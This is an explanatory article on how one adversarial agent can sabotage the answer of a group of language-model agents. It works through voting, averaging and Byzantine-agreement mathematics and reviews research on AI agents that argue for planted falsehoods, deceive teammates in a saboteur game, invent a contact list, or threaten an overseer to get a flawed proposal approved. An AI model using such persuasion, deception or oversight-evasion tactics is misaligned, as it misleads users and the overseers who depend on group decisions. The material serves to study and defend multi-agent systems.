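# One adversarial member in a consensus-seeking group of AI agents

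## How groups of AI agents reach one answer, and how one member can sabotage it

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role, a running record of what has happened, and a way to act on what it writes, such as sending a message or searching the web. Developers now often run several agents on the same problem, let them read and criticise each other's work, and take one answer from the group. According to xAI's *Model Capabilities*, the company sells a version of its Grok model in which several agents discuss a user's query and a "leader agent" turns the discussion into the final reply. xAI recommends four agents for a narrow query and sixteen for a broad one.

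A group of AI agents ought to be safer than a single agent because its members can check one another and expose mistakes, as Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) write in *Believed but Not Said*. This reasoning assumes that every member is trying to get the answer right. A member that secretly works toward a wrong answer, or to prevent any answer, breaks that assumption, and experimental results differ sharply on how much this harms the group.

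*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, requires such a system to have at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The participants may all run on the same model. A program that asks a model the same question ten times and keeps the most common reply does not qualify, because no reply influences any other.

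### From first answers to a shared one

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, write a single step of an agent's work as

(m, y) ~ π(· | h).

Here h is the agent's context, which consists of the task, the agent's own instructions, and the earlier messages and decisions it can see. The agent, π, uses this context to produce a message m for the others and a current decision y. The sign ~ means that the output is drawn at random, so the same context can lead to different answers. The weak point in the formula is h, because in a discussion it comes to include what the other members write, and the agent has no separate memory that could keep an earlier conviction unchanged.

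The most common arrangement is called multi-agent debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a version in which each agent first answers alone and gives its reasons. In each discussion round that follows, every agent receives the question again with the others' latest responses, and may revise its answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a decision rule, here majority vote, turns the final answers into the group's answer.

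Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, are asked which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. The right answer is Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours, while Saturn takes a little over ten and a half. A, B and D start with Jupiter, and C starts with Saturn. In the first discussion round, C reads the other three answers, finds a day length for Jupiter that is shorter than its own figure for Saturn, and switches to Jupiter. No agent changes its answer in the second round, and the group unanimously answers Jupiter.

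In this harmless run, the group would have answered Jupiter by three votes to one without any discussion, so the discussion corrected C's answer but did not change the group's. Because a vote alone can give the same answer, *Debate or Vote* (2025) compares debate with a majority vote taken without discussion. It found that the vote accounts for nearly all of the gain, according to the summary by Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. C may have switched because the figure convinced it or because it stood alone against three, and the final vote would be the same in either case. The second reason would be conformity, which means changing an answer because others hold a different one, not because of new evidence.

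Designs vary a good deal around this pattern. Pappu and colleagues mostly use four members and four rounds, with a random speaking order and a closing majority vote. Huang and colleagues let ten members talk for sixteen rounds. Each member speaks once per round and sees only the current round and the previous five. Sun and colleagues use a unanimity rule instead of a vote. Their agents choose positions on a line from 0 to 20, and the group succeeds only if all the honest members are at the same position within ten rounds. xAI uses a leader agent that acts as a chair.

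### What makes a member adversarial

An adversarial member looks like any other participant but aims to make the group's answer wrong or to prevent one. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "insider" from computer security for an adversarial member that sees what an ordinary member in its place would see, sends messages and declares decisions. It cannot alter the other agents, so its "only means of influence is persuasion". It does have the advantage of knowing the honest members' instructions and holding transcripts of earlier discussions.

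How much an adversarial member can do also depends on whether its own vote counts. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* uses the majority answer among all agents. Ju and colleagues count only the honest members' final answers, so the adversarial member can affect the result only through what it says to the others.

Now suppose D is adversarial. D first answers Saturn, and so does C, though C does so by mistake. The group starts out split two against two, and C and D can be told apart only by how they respond to evidence. Given the correct figures, C may well change its answer. D will claim that the figure for Jupiter applies only to the tops of its clouds, and when A objects, D will find another reason to doubt it. An honest member tries to answer correctly, whether or not it succeeds, so C is honest even though its mistake helps D.

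An attacker can sabotage a group without being a member of it. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of adversary. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, a user-level adversary works through an authorised user's access, a member adversary controls one or more participants, and an infrastructure adversary controls shared components such as the coordinator or the router that passes messages. If someone intercepts agent A's message and rewrites it before agent B reads it, A is still honest, and B could discover the change by asking A again.

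Collusion is a separate problem. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which models a group of six, compares an attack in which one compromised agent introduces unsupported claims in the first round with one in which two compromised agents make matching claims. The two can appear to confirm each other independently, whereas a lone adversary can gain support only from members that are honestly mistaken or that it has persuaded. The lone adversary is therefore the cleaner test of how discussion affects a group.

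Huang and colleagues name three ways hostile messages can enter the group. An attacker may have compromised one of the agents, such as one that operates a tool for the others. An agent may consult a poisoned source, in which somebody has planted false material, and repeat what it finds. Or, if the group accepts participants over an open protocol, one of them may belong to a stranger with other purposes. The poisoned source is a borderline case. The agent that repeats it has no hidden aim, and Yang and colleagues would place the attacker outside the system. The difference doesn't matter to B when it first reads the message, but it may matter later, because an agent that was merely misinformed can drop the claim when the others contradict it, while the adversary in most experiments never does.

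### Three kinds of damage

The most obvious damage is a wrong group answer. D's story about the cloud tops persuades B, C has not changed its answer, and the group reports Saturn by three votes to one.

The group may also fail to decide. If A and B refuse to switch while C stays with D, the vote is tied when the last round ends. Some saboteurs want only this. The insider in Sun and colleagues' number game, for example, has no preferred number and succeeds whenever the honest members have not agreed by the deadline.

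How an attacked group fails can depend on the model behind it. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports a test in which group members had to piece together a fact from scattered evidence. Without a deceiver, 99 of 360 runs ended without a majority for the truth, mostly because no majority formed. With one deceiver, the number rose to 309, split about evenly between runs with no consensus and runs with a majority for the false answer. Groups built on DeepSeek-v4-pro tended to settle on the planted falsehood, while those built on Grok-4.5 more often answered "unknown" and failed to reach a consensus. A score that records only right and wrong would hide this difference, which matters because users can see when a group fails to agree but usually can't tell when it has agreed on something false.

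The remaining kind of damage affects the honest members. C might vote for Jupiter with the others but say Saturn when asked separately. This private answer, which the other members cannot see, is the closest thing to a belief that an experimenter can measure in an agent. It matters whenever the same agents carry their record of the discussion into another task.

A group's reported answer can differ from what its members individually conclude. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes groups of agents discussing news articles, where one malicious agent was given invented evidence and the others had true but partial accounts. The invented material appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, but only 37.4% of the normal agents included it in their own conclusions. Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which members privately gave a false answer that they seldom endorsed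 in the discussion.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Nobody appears to have documented one adversarial member sabotaging the joint answer of a system in real use, though some incidents come close.

One example comes from the AI Village. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes it as a long-running community of agents that pursue open-ended goals in the real world, each with its own computer, internet access and a shared group chat. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes AI Digest's account of the agents' attempt to organise an event, in which the OpenAI model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Every other agent came to believe in the list, and the group wasted more than eight hours. This was an honest error by the definition above, but it is still troubling because the group accepted a false claim without a skilled advocate arguing for it.

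The same community later staged sabotage as a game. In AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, twelve agents in the usual set-up were asked to build a role-playing game together. Each agent secretly rolled a die at the start of the day and became a saboteur if it rolled a 1. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 deceived the rest, each on its second try. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. The result is mildly reassuring, but these agents were playing a game about saboteurs and had reason to be suspicious, unlike members of an ordinary working group.

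Hostile agents belonging to third parties exist. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an analysis found many cases of agents instructed to scam or hack the others. But the agents on Moltbook aren't trying to reach a shared answer, so the evidence on sabotaged group decisions comes from simulations, in which researchers assemble a group, add an adversary and count the outcomes.

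### Will the group absorb the sabotage or give way?

There are good reasons to expect the honest members to win. In a group of ten under majority rule, nine correct members can outvote one adversary. If the adversary argues for its answer, any of the other nine can rebut it. Even if none of them does, combining many views dilutes each one, whether it is good or bad. Pappu and colleagues observed that teams looked for a middle position even after learning which member was the expert, and that larger teams fell further short of the expert's performance. They suggest that the same tendency to compromise filters out a saboteur, whose efforts reduced their teams' performance only slightly in ranking tasks.

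*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A stream of hostile signals did more harm to a single agent that read every source itself than to a group in which three analysts, each with different information, reported to two coordinators. The false signals came from social media, though, so the experiment shows a group diluting false information from outside but doesn't test whether it can resist one of its own members.

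Others expect the group to give way to the adversary. A debate protocol asks members in every round to reconsider their answers after reading what the others have written. Honest members sometimes change their minds, but the adversary never does, so over several rounds the group can move toward the adversary's answer. Each member that switches also gives the false answer another apparently independent supporter. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement is weaker evidence than it appears when members share a model or an information source. An argument that persuades one copy of a model may well persuade another. Pappu and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that training models to be helpful and agreeable also makes them more inclined to seek consensus.

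Discussion can also cause a group to lose the facts it would need for a rebuttal. In the experiment on news articles, groups with a malicious member retained 19.3% of the critical facts after three rounds, compared with 46.5% for groups without one. The model behind the agents, GPT-4.1, was capable of spotting the lies, since it identified every piece of misinformation when given the complete article.

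Both expectations start from members' readiness to accommodate one another, but they differ on what accommodation involves. If the group is agreeing on a ranking or a number, a member can meet a saboteur halfway, and that concession does less harm in a larger group. A member choosing between Jupiter and Saturn cannot compromise, so to reach agreement it must either persuade the others or give up its own answer.

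## What theory predicts for voting, averaging and agreement with one hostile member

A group choosing between two answers, such as Jupiter and Saturn, can vote, and a group settling on a number can average. Mathematicians and sociologists worked out how both procedures behave long before AI agents existed. Their results show how much damage one adversarial member can do just by casting a vote or submitting a number, without persuading anyone. The damage depends on the rule and, for averaging, even more on how many times the group repeats it.

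### One hostile vote among five

Take five members and a question with two possible answers. Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, define a voter's competence as the probability p that the voter picks the correct option of the two. Suppose that p is 0.7 for every member and that the members err independently, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right when three, four or five members are right:

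three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360

five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which members are right. The sum is 0.837, so the group answers 83.7% of questions correctly, although each member alone answers 70% correctly. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem describes this improvement.

Now replace one of the five with an adversarial member that always votes for the wrong answer. The majority is right only if at least three of the four honest members are:

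4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 0.412 + 0.240 = 0.652.

If each honest member is right 70% of the time, one saboteur in a group of five lowers the accuracy of a majority vote to 65.2%, which is worse than one honest member working alone. Voting beats a single honest member only if honest members are individually right more than about 77% of the time. At 90% individual accuracy, the saboteur lowers the group's accuracy from 99.1% to 94.8%, which means about six times as many wrong answers.

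The hostile vote matters only when the other four split two against two. An honest fifth member would have broken that tie correctly with probability p, so the loss is

p × P(the other four split evenly) = 0.7 × 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.185.

The honest members split evenly on 26.5% of questions when each is 70% accurate, but on only 4.9% when each is 90% accurate, which is why the adversarial member does much less harm in the second case. One adversarial member also does less harm in a larger group. In a group of eleven at 70% accuracy, it lowers the majority's accuracy from 92.2% to 85.0%, a loss of about 7 percentage points, compared with 18.5 in the group of five.

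If the fifth seat were empty and a coin flip settled ties, the four honest members would be right 78.4% of the time. So about 5 points of the 18.5-point loss come from losing a competent voter, and about 13 come from having a hostile one.

### When honest members make the same mistakes

AI agents may all be copies of one model, so it is optimistic to assume that their errors are independent. How correlated errors change the calculations depends on what causes the correlation.

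Suppose the honest members' errors are partly correlated, so that on half of all questions they all give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and on the other half they err independently as before. Five honest members now score 76.8%, and four with a saboteur score 67.6%. The gain from voting has halved. The damage from the saboteur has also halved, because one vote cannot overturn a unanimous answer from the other four. If the honest members always gave the same answer, the group would score 70% with or without the saboteur, no better than one honest member alone.

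Correlation can also arise because some questions are harder for everyone. Suppose each honest member is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 50% on the hard half, which still averages 70%. Five honest members score 74.6%, and replacing one with a saboteur lowers this to 63.0%, below the 65.2% of the independent case. Most of the errors are on the hard half, where the sabotaged group is right only 31% of the time. An adversarial member could therefore vote honestly on the easy questions, do only slightly less damage overall, and look reliable when a hard question came up.

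None of these calculations include discussion. If the saboteur persuades one honest member during discussion to vote for the wrong answer too, the remaining three must all be right for the group to answer correctly.

| Group of five | Each honest member right 70% of the time | Each honest member right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest members | 83.7% | 99.1% |
| Four honest, one adversarial | 65.2% | 94.8% |
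| Three honest, one adversarial, one persuaded | 34.3% | 72.9% |

At either level of competence, converting one member harms the group more than the saboteur's own vote did. Correlation between members doesn't prevent this, because copies of one model may all be misled by the same argument. Majority voting limits the effect of an adversarial member's vote but not of its messages.

### Averaging once, and averaging again

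Three honest members, A, B and C, estimate a quantity at 10, and the adversarial member, D, says 50. The average is

(10 + 10 + 10 + 50) / 4 = 20.

D has moved the result by a quarter of the distance between its own number and everyone else's. In a group of ten it would have moved it by a tenth, to 14. This is dilution in its simplest form, but D can overcome it by giving a more extreme number. If D says 5,000 instead of 50, it raises the average of four to about 1,258. Voting doesn't have this weakness, because a vote counts once however extreme the voter is. Dilution protects an average only if something else, such as a fixed scale, limits what D can plausibly say.

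In a discussion, members see one another's estimates and revise, then see the revised estimates and revise again. The standard model of this process comes from DeGroot (1974), in *Reaching a Consensus*. DeGroot wrote it for people whose opinions are whole probability distributions, and noted that it also covers opinions that are single numbers. Each member i gives every member j, itself included, a fixed weight w_ij, and its weights add up to 1. Its next estimate is the weighted average of the present ones:

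x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

If all four members weight each other equally and D also follows the averaging rule, they all move to 20 in the first round and stay there, because no disagreement is left to average.

D has no reason to play along, though. Let the honest members keep averaging all four estimates while D puts its entire weight on itself and repeats 50. In models of opinion change this is a stubborn member, one that influences others and never changes its own position. After one round the honest members are at 20 as before. In the next round they average three 20s and a 50, which gives 27.5. Three quarters of each new estimate comes from the honest members and one quarter from D, so the gap between them and D shrinks by a quarter every round. After t rounds the honest estimate is

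50 − 40 × (3/4)ᵗ,

which is 37.3 after four rounds and 50 in the limit. No compromise is stable along the way, since at any value below 50 another averaging with D pulls the group up again. The group ends in perfect consensus on D's number.

Adding honest members only delays this. With nine of them the factor is 9/10 instead of 3/4, so they are at 23.8 after four rounds and 42.6 after sixteen. Repeated averaging can therefore bring the group to the saboteur's value, even though averaging once dilutes the saboteur's influence.

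The honest members go wrong by counting D's estimate in every round as if it were new evidence, when D is only repeating it. A member that reasoned properly about probabilities would take the estimate into account in the first round and ignore the repeats. The lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course says that repeated averaging typically has no basis in rational learning, but still teaches it as a useful model. Whether AI agents behave this way has to be tested, and Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* that agents mostly average and that stubborn ones dominate the result.

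### Members that hold on to their first estimate

What the honest members in DeGroot's model lack is memory. Once they have moved to 20, nothing in the formula records that they began at 10. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, developed a model in which the original reasons for an opinion keep acting on it throughout the discussion. In a simple form of it, a member gives a share α of its weight to the current opinions of the group and keeps the remaining 1 − α on its own first opinion:

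x_i(t + 1) = α Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − α) x_i(0).

Let α be one half, and let D go on repeating 50. In the first round an honest member takes half of its own 10 and half of the group average of 20, and arrives at 15. It settles at the value x that the rule leaves unchanged:

x = ½ × 10 + ½ × (3x + 50)/4, so x = 18.

| Rounds of averaging | No weight on first estimate | Half the weight on first estimate |
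|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 37.3 | 17.8 |
| Limit | 50 | 18 |

However long they talk, the honest members finish slightly closer to their own estimate than if they had averaged all four numbers once and stopped. D still has more influence than its direct weight suggests. Each honest member gives D's opinion a weight of one eighth (half of a quarter), but ends up a fifth of the way from 10 to 50 because it also listens to the other honest members, which D has moved too.

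The protection depends on how much weight members keep on their first estimates. With a tenth of their weight there instead of half, the honest members settle at 37.7, most of the way to D. DeGroot's model is the limiting case, in which α approaches 1 and members stop giving their first estimates any continuing weight. Friedkin and Johnsen also work out a case with two people, one of whom never changes opinion. The other closes a fixed fraction of the gap between them. If that person weights both opinions equally, they close a third of the gap when α is one half and all of it when α is 1.

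When members hold on to their first opinions, the group may never agree. If the honest members start at 8, 10 and 12 instead of all at 10, they end at 17, 18 and 19, with D still at 50. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) calls such lasting first opinions "prejudices" and notes that they can prevent a consensus in general. An honest member that started at 30 by mistake would also correct only part of its error, however good the others' reasons were.

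### Discarding the extremes

Another remedy is to ignore outlying estimates by using the median or a trimmed average. The median is the middle estimate when all are sorted, or the midpoint between the two middle ones if the number of estimates is even. A trimmed average drops the f highest and f lowest estimates and averages the rest, where f is the number of adversarial members the group should tolerate.

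Suppose four honest members say 6, 9, 11 and 14, and the saboteur says 50. The plain average is 18. The median is 11, and the trimmed average, after dropping 6 and 50, is 11.3. If the saboteur says 5,000 instead, the plain average rises to 1,008, but the median and trimmed average don't change.

Both rules keep the result within the range of the honest estimates as long as honest members are the majority, which requires at least 2f + 1 members in total. With one saboteur, trimming either removes its number or keeps it because it lies between two honest ones. The saboteur can still shift the result within that range. In the example, the honest members alone would have averaged 10, but the hostile number causes the group to drop 6 from the bottom, which raises the trimmed average to 11.3. The more the honest members disagree, the further the saboteur can shift the result.

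Trimming also removes the drift toward a stubborn member. Suppose the honest members of a group of four start at 4, 10 and 16 while D repeats 50. Each honest member drops the lowest and highest values, 4 and 50, and averages 10 and 16 to get 13. In the next round D's 50 is again the highest value and is dropped, so the honest members stay at 13.

This assumes that D tells everyone the same thing. Suppose that in a group of three, A says 4, B says 16, and D reports −50 to A and 50 to B. A sees −50, 4 and 16, drops the highest and lowest, and stays at 4. B sees 4, 16 and 50 and stays at 16. This can repeat forever, with A and B never getting any closer. If the group has a fourth member who is honest, the disagreement at least halves in every round. Call the three honest estimates a, b and c in ascending order. Trimming never removes b, whatever D sends to each member, so each honest member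 averages b with some number between a and c. Two such averages can differ by at most half the distance from a to c.

Every member must also hear from enough of the others. For example, six honest members might form two clusters of three, one at 4 and one at 16, with each member hearing from its own cluster and one outsider. The outsider's number is always the extreme one, so everybody discards it, and the clusters never agree, even without a saboteur. Research in this field, called resilient consensus, therefore puts conditions on the network as well as on the number of hostile members.

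A rule that discards extreme answers does so whether they come from a saboteur or an expert. If the true value is 50 and only D reports it, the median of 10, 10, 10 and 50 is still 10. Both rules also need answers that can be ordered. Jupiter and Saturn have no median, so a group choosing between them has to go back to counting votes.

### Why it takes four members to tolerate one

There is a separate literature on the case in which D tells A one thing and B another. Pease, Shostak and Lamport encountered this problem in the design of SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft, and wrote about it in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). SIFT's processors had to agree on clock times, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests. The designers first assumed that simple majority votes would be enough, and the paper came about because they gradually discovered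 that this was wrong.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, and some of them are traitors. Distributed computing took the term "Byzantine member" from this story to describe a participant that may behave in any way, including maliciously. Lamport writes in his notes on the paper that its main purpose was to give the problem its new name.

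The 1980 paper defines interactive consistency as a state in which every honest member has the same list of everybody's values, and the entry for each honest member is the value that member really holds. If members can send each other only unsigned messages, a group with f Byzantine members can achieve this if and only if it has at least 3f + 1 members in total. One Byzantine member therefore requires a group of at least four, and two require at least seven.

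For four members, the procedure takes two rounds. In the first, each member sends its value to the others. In the second, each passes on what it heard. Suppose A, B and C hold 9, 10 and 11, and D, the hostile member, reports 50 to A and B but 0 to C. After the second round, each honest member has three reports of D's value (50, 50 and 0) and records the majority value, 50.

| Member | Heard from D | Heard from the other two honest members | Recorded for D |
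|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 from B, 0 from C | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 from A, 0 from C | 50 |
| C | 0 | 50 from A, 50 from B | 50 |

If D had told A, B and C each a different number, all three would have seen three different reports and recorded a blank. D can also lie about what the others said, but this has little effect. A hears B's value from both B and C, and these two reports outvote whatever D claims B said. D also cannot stall the group by staying silent, because a member that misses an expected message picks a value at random and continues. The procedure therefore has liveness, meaning it reaches a decision in time.

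With three members there is no such safeguard. Lamport and colleagues show this with a commander and two lieutenants. In one version, a loyal commander orders an attack, and the second lieutenant, a traitor, claims to have heard "retreat". In the other, the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to the first lieutenant and "retreat" to the second. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both versions. It must attack in the first, because the commander is loyal there, so it must also attack in the second. By the same argument, the second lieutenant, who is loyal in the second version, must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Pease and colleagues prove that more rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep the two versions looking the same indefinitely.

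The general bound follows from this case. If some procedure let 3f members cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating f members. One traitor among the three would control at most f simulated members, so the procedure would solve the problem for three generals, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, where generals need only attack within ten minutes of each other. This fits the failure of trimmed averaging with three members.

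The bound is less relevant to AI groups than its fame suggests, because it depends on members being able to send conflicting messages without getting caught. If every message has an unforgeable signature, two honest members can compare what D sent them and see the contradiction. The 1980 procedure for signed messages works for any number of Byzantine members. Lamport's later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues gives 2f + 1 members as sufficient with signatures, a size at which the honest members also have a majority if they go on to vote. A group chat in which everyone reads the same transcript has much the same effect as signatures. Most of the debates in this field work that way, and the hostile agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) also can't send different messages to different members. The bound applies in full where agents send each other private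 messages.

### Agreement on a false answer

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that honest members will work from the same list. Pease and colleagues state that the entry for a faulty member may be arbitrary, and how far that entry distorts the answer depends on the rule the group then applies to the list. In the example above, A, B and C all hold the list 9, 10, 11, 50. They agree on 20 if they take the plain average and on 10.5 if they take the median, and both outcomes count as successes under the procedure.

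Besides agreement, Lamport and colleagues require that a few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan. They say that a bad plan is hard to define and do not try to define it. They justify majority voting by arguing that a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither plan is bad in that case.

That is reasonable for a choice between attacking and retreating, where an even split among competent generals suggests that both plans have merit. It fails for a question with a right answer. If the answer is Jupiter, and two honest members say Jupiter and two say Saturn, a saboteur that breaks the tie for Saturn makes the group's answer wrong. Such even splits account for all of the loss in the voting example, 18.5 points at 70% accuracy.

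The theorem also does not protect honest members from a bad argument. It assumes that they follow the procedure and that each has a value of its own to report. If D persuades B that the answer is Saturn, B still follows the procedure by reporting Saturn, and A and C correctly record Saturn as B's value.

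## How a test isolates the effect of one adversarial member

An experimenter needs extra comparison teams to measure how much an adversarial member persuades the others. If a group of honest members is run once, then run again with one of them made adversarial, the drop in score can combine three losses: the group has one fewer honest member, it counts a vote for the wrong answer, and the adversarial member may have persuaded some of the others. Only persuasion depends on discussion. In the voting example, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 65.2% in such a comparison, even though the members exchanged no messages.

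### Comparison teams

Suppose an experimenter puts the same 200 questions to four teams. The first has five honest members, and the second has only four. The third has four honest members and a silent wrong voter, who sends no messages and votes for a wrong answer at the end. The fourth has four honest members and a fifth who both argues and votes for the wrong answer. All members answer once before they see any messages, so every team also produces a vote without discussion. A coin toss settles ties. The results below are invented.

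| Team | Right without discussion | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest | 84% | 86% |
| Four honest | 78% | 82% |
| Four honest, one silent wrong voter | 65% | 71% |
| Four honest, one wrong voter who argues | 65% | 52% |

After discussion, the attacked team scores 34 points lower than the team of five honest members. Losing one honest member accounts for 4 of those points (86 to 82), the wrong vote for 11 (82 to 71) and persuasion for 19 (71 to 52).

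The attacked team did 13 points worse in its vote after discussion than in its vote before. This comparison rightly leaves out the effects of the missing member and the wrong vote, which are the same both times, but it understates the effect of persuasion. The team with the silent voter gained 6 points through discussion, and the attacked team would presumably have gained about as much if its fifth member had kept quiet. Persuasion therefore lowered the attacked team's result by about 19 points, counting both the 13 it lost and the 6 it didn't gain.

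How the loss divides between persuasion and the wrong vote depends somewhat on which is subtracted first. Suppose the four honest members hear the adversarial member argue, and they get 65% right when its vote is ignored. Persuasion then accounts for 17 points of the loss (82 to 65) and the wrong vote for 13 (65 to 52). The total is still 30, but the vote accounts for more of it in this order because the argument has left the honest members evenly split more often.

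The silent voter must stay invisible until the vote. If the others see its answer, some may conform to it, and the team no longer measures the effect of the vote alone. An invisible voter needs no separate runs, since the experimenter can add a wrong vote to the four-member team's final answers. A useful fifth comparison is to show the others a wrong answer without reasons, which separates the effect of conformity from that of argument. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) varied the adversarial message in four steps, from a bare answer to an elaborate false derivation. Among the questions every honest member first answered correctly, they measured the share on which at least one honest member ended up wrong. This flip rate was 7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0% across the four steps, with no steady trend. They conclude that the presence of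 a committed wrong member matters more than the quality of its argument, but with 100 questions per version they could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

The four-member team is also an imperfect comparison, because it is smaller as well as lacking one honest member. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify or overturn the preferences of individual models, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to group size. Some of the 4-point loss could therefore come from the change in size.

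### Choices that change the result

An experimenter can add an adversarial member to a group or replace an honest member with one. Adding one keeps all the honest members but makes the group larger. Replacing one keeps the size fixed, but the measured effect then depends on the comparison group. Nilayam and colleagues gave hard mathematics problems to three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, which were right 42% of the time by the last round. They then replaced one copy with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The two remaining copies finished at 71% when the replacement was honest and at 22% when it was adversarial. Accuracy under attack was therefore 20 points lower than in the original group and 49 points lower than in the group with an honest replacement.

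Counting the adversarial member's vote can make an attack look more persuasive than it is. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, let every member vote, including the adversarial one. When the group had only two members, accuracy was close to zero, in large part because a single honest member can at best tie the vote.

Who knows the truth at the start also matters. Pappu and colleagues told the saboteur the worst possible ranking and gave the others no special information, so the saboteur was the best-informed member. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that a screening model often answered correctly and almost never answered with the planted falsehood, so when that falsehood later appeared in an honest member's private answer, it had very probably come from the adversarial member rather than from the honest member's own ignorance.

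These two experiments differ just as much in how believable the falsehood is. The worst possible ranking puts the most useful survival items far down the list, where ordinary knowledge is enough to raise doubts. Huang and colleagues took many of their false answers from other questions of the same kind. For example, the adversarial members plausibly but falsely claimed that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies rather than Amsterdam.

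In both experiments, the adversarial member received its wrong answer in advance. This makes runs comparable but may understate the danger, because a real saboteur could choose whichever wrong answer the group seemed most likely to accept.

If the adversarial member is more capable than the others or writes longer messages, the test measures those advantages along with its hostility. Nilayam and colleagues set the same limit on message length for everyone, and in some runs they used another copy of the honest members' model as the adversary. Matching different models by size would not be enough. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) reports that small models can be effective persuaders and can resist influence as well as larger ones.

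Honest members may also behave differently if they expect sabotage. Amayuelas and colleagues warned them that an adversary might be present, which generally raised accuracy, though not for every model. Huang and colleagues did not warn members or ask them to check claims, because they wanted to see how an open discussion works by default.

An adversarial member may fail to act as an adversary, in which case a group that does well against it has not withstood much of an attack. Amayuelas and colleagues remind the adversary of its answer after every round so that the group doesn't persuade it to change. When Nilayam and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the adversary, 24% of its first answers were unusable because it kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space.

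Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested pairs of agents and found that they did not always follow their instructions. In most tests, one agent tried to get a flawed proposal past an overseer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the runs that called for threats, and agents told to persuade without inventing anything still made false claims in 57% of runs. The paper therefore reports two effects for the instruction to threaten. It raised approvals by 5.7 percentage points over all runs, and by 15.0 points in the runs where the agent actually attempted threats and broke no other instruction.

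The larger figure is hard to interpret because runs in which an agent complies may differ in other ways from runs in which it refuses. An alternative is to divide the instruction's average effect across all runs by the share of runs that contain an attempt. This assumes that the instruction changes nothing in the other runs. If an instruction raises approvals by 6 points and 60% of runs contain an attempt, the estimated effect of an attempt is 10 points. Smith and colleagues use a version of this calculation to estimate an effect of 9.5 points for threats, and they think even that is too high. They also note that the influencing agent could keep trying after a rejection, while the ordinary runs ended at the first decision, so the overseer had more opportunities to approve in the runs with an attack.

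### What the measures reveal and miss

| Measure | Reveals | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | How often the group's answer is right | Which loss caused a fall; gains and losses that cancel out |
| Change in accuracy between rounds | Whether the group gets worse as it talks | Improvement that an undisturbed discussion would have brought |
| Agreement with the adversarial member | Whether others move to its particular answer | Members that were there already by mistake; members that end up with another wrong answer |
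| Flip rate | Right answers that honest members give up | Wrong answers that the group would otherwise have corrected |
| Private answers | Changes of mind that members don't announce | Whether the group's answer changed |

Some of these measures are more informative together. Amayuelas and colleagues track the group's accuracy and its agreement with the adversarial member from round to round. If accuracy falls while agreement rises, persuasion is the likely cause. If both fall, something else is lowering accuracy.

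Final accuracy alone can hide changes in which answers are right. In one comparison by Nilayam and colleagues, honest copies of GPT-4.1 finished with 1,173 right answers both with and without an adversarial copy in the group. But 78 answers were right only without the adversary, and another 78 were right only with it. They suggest that the adversary misled members on some questions and kept them from talking themselves out of a right answer on others. Chance could explain part of this, because the same group may answer differently if it repeats a question. Comparing two sets of all-honest runs would show how many answers change without an adversary.

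The Llama groups had a flip rate of 13.6% even without an adversary, and 30.8% with an adversarial copy of the same model. The rate also depends on the number of honest members, because one member's lapse is enough to cause a flip. If each honest member independently abandons a right answer 5% of the time, the flip rate is 9.8% with two honest members, 14.3% with three and 37% with nine. The all-honest Llama groups had three honest members and the attacked groups had two, so the difference between 13.6% and 30.8% probably understates the damage the adversary did.

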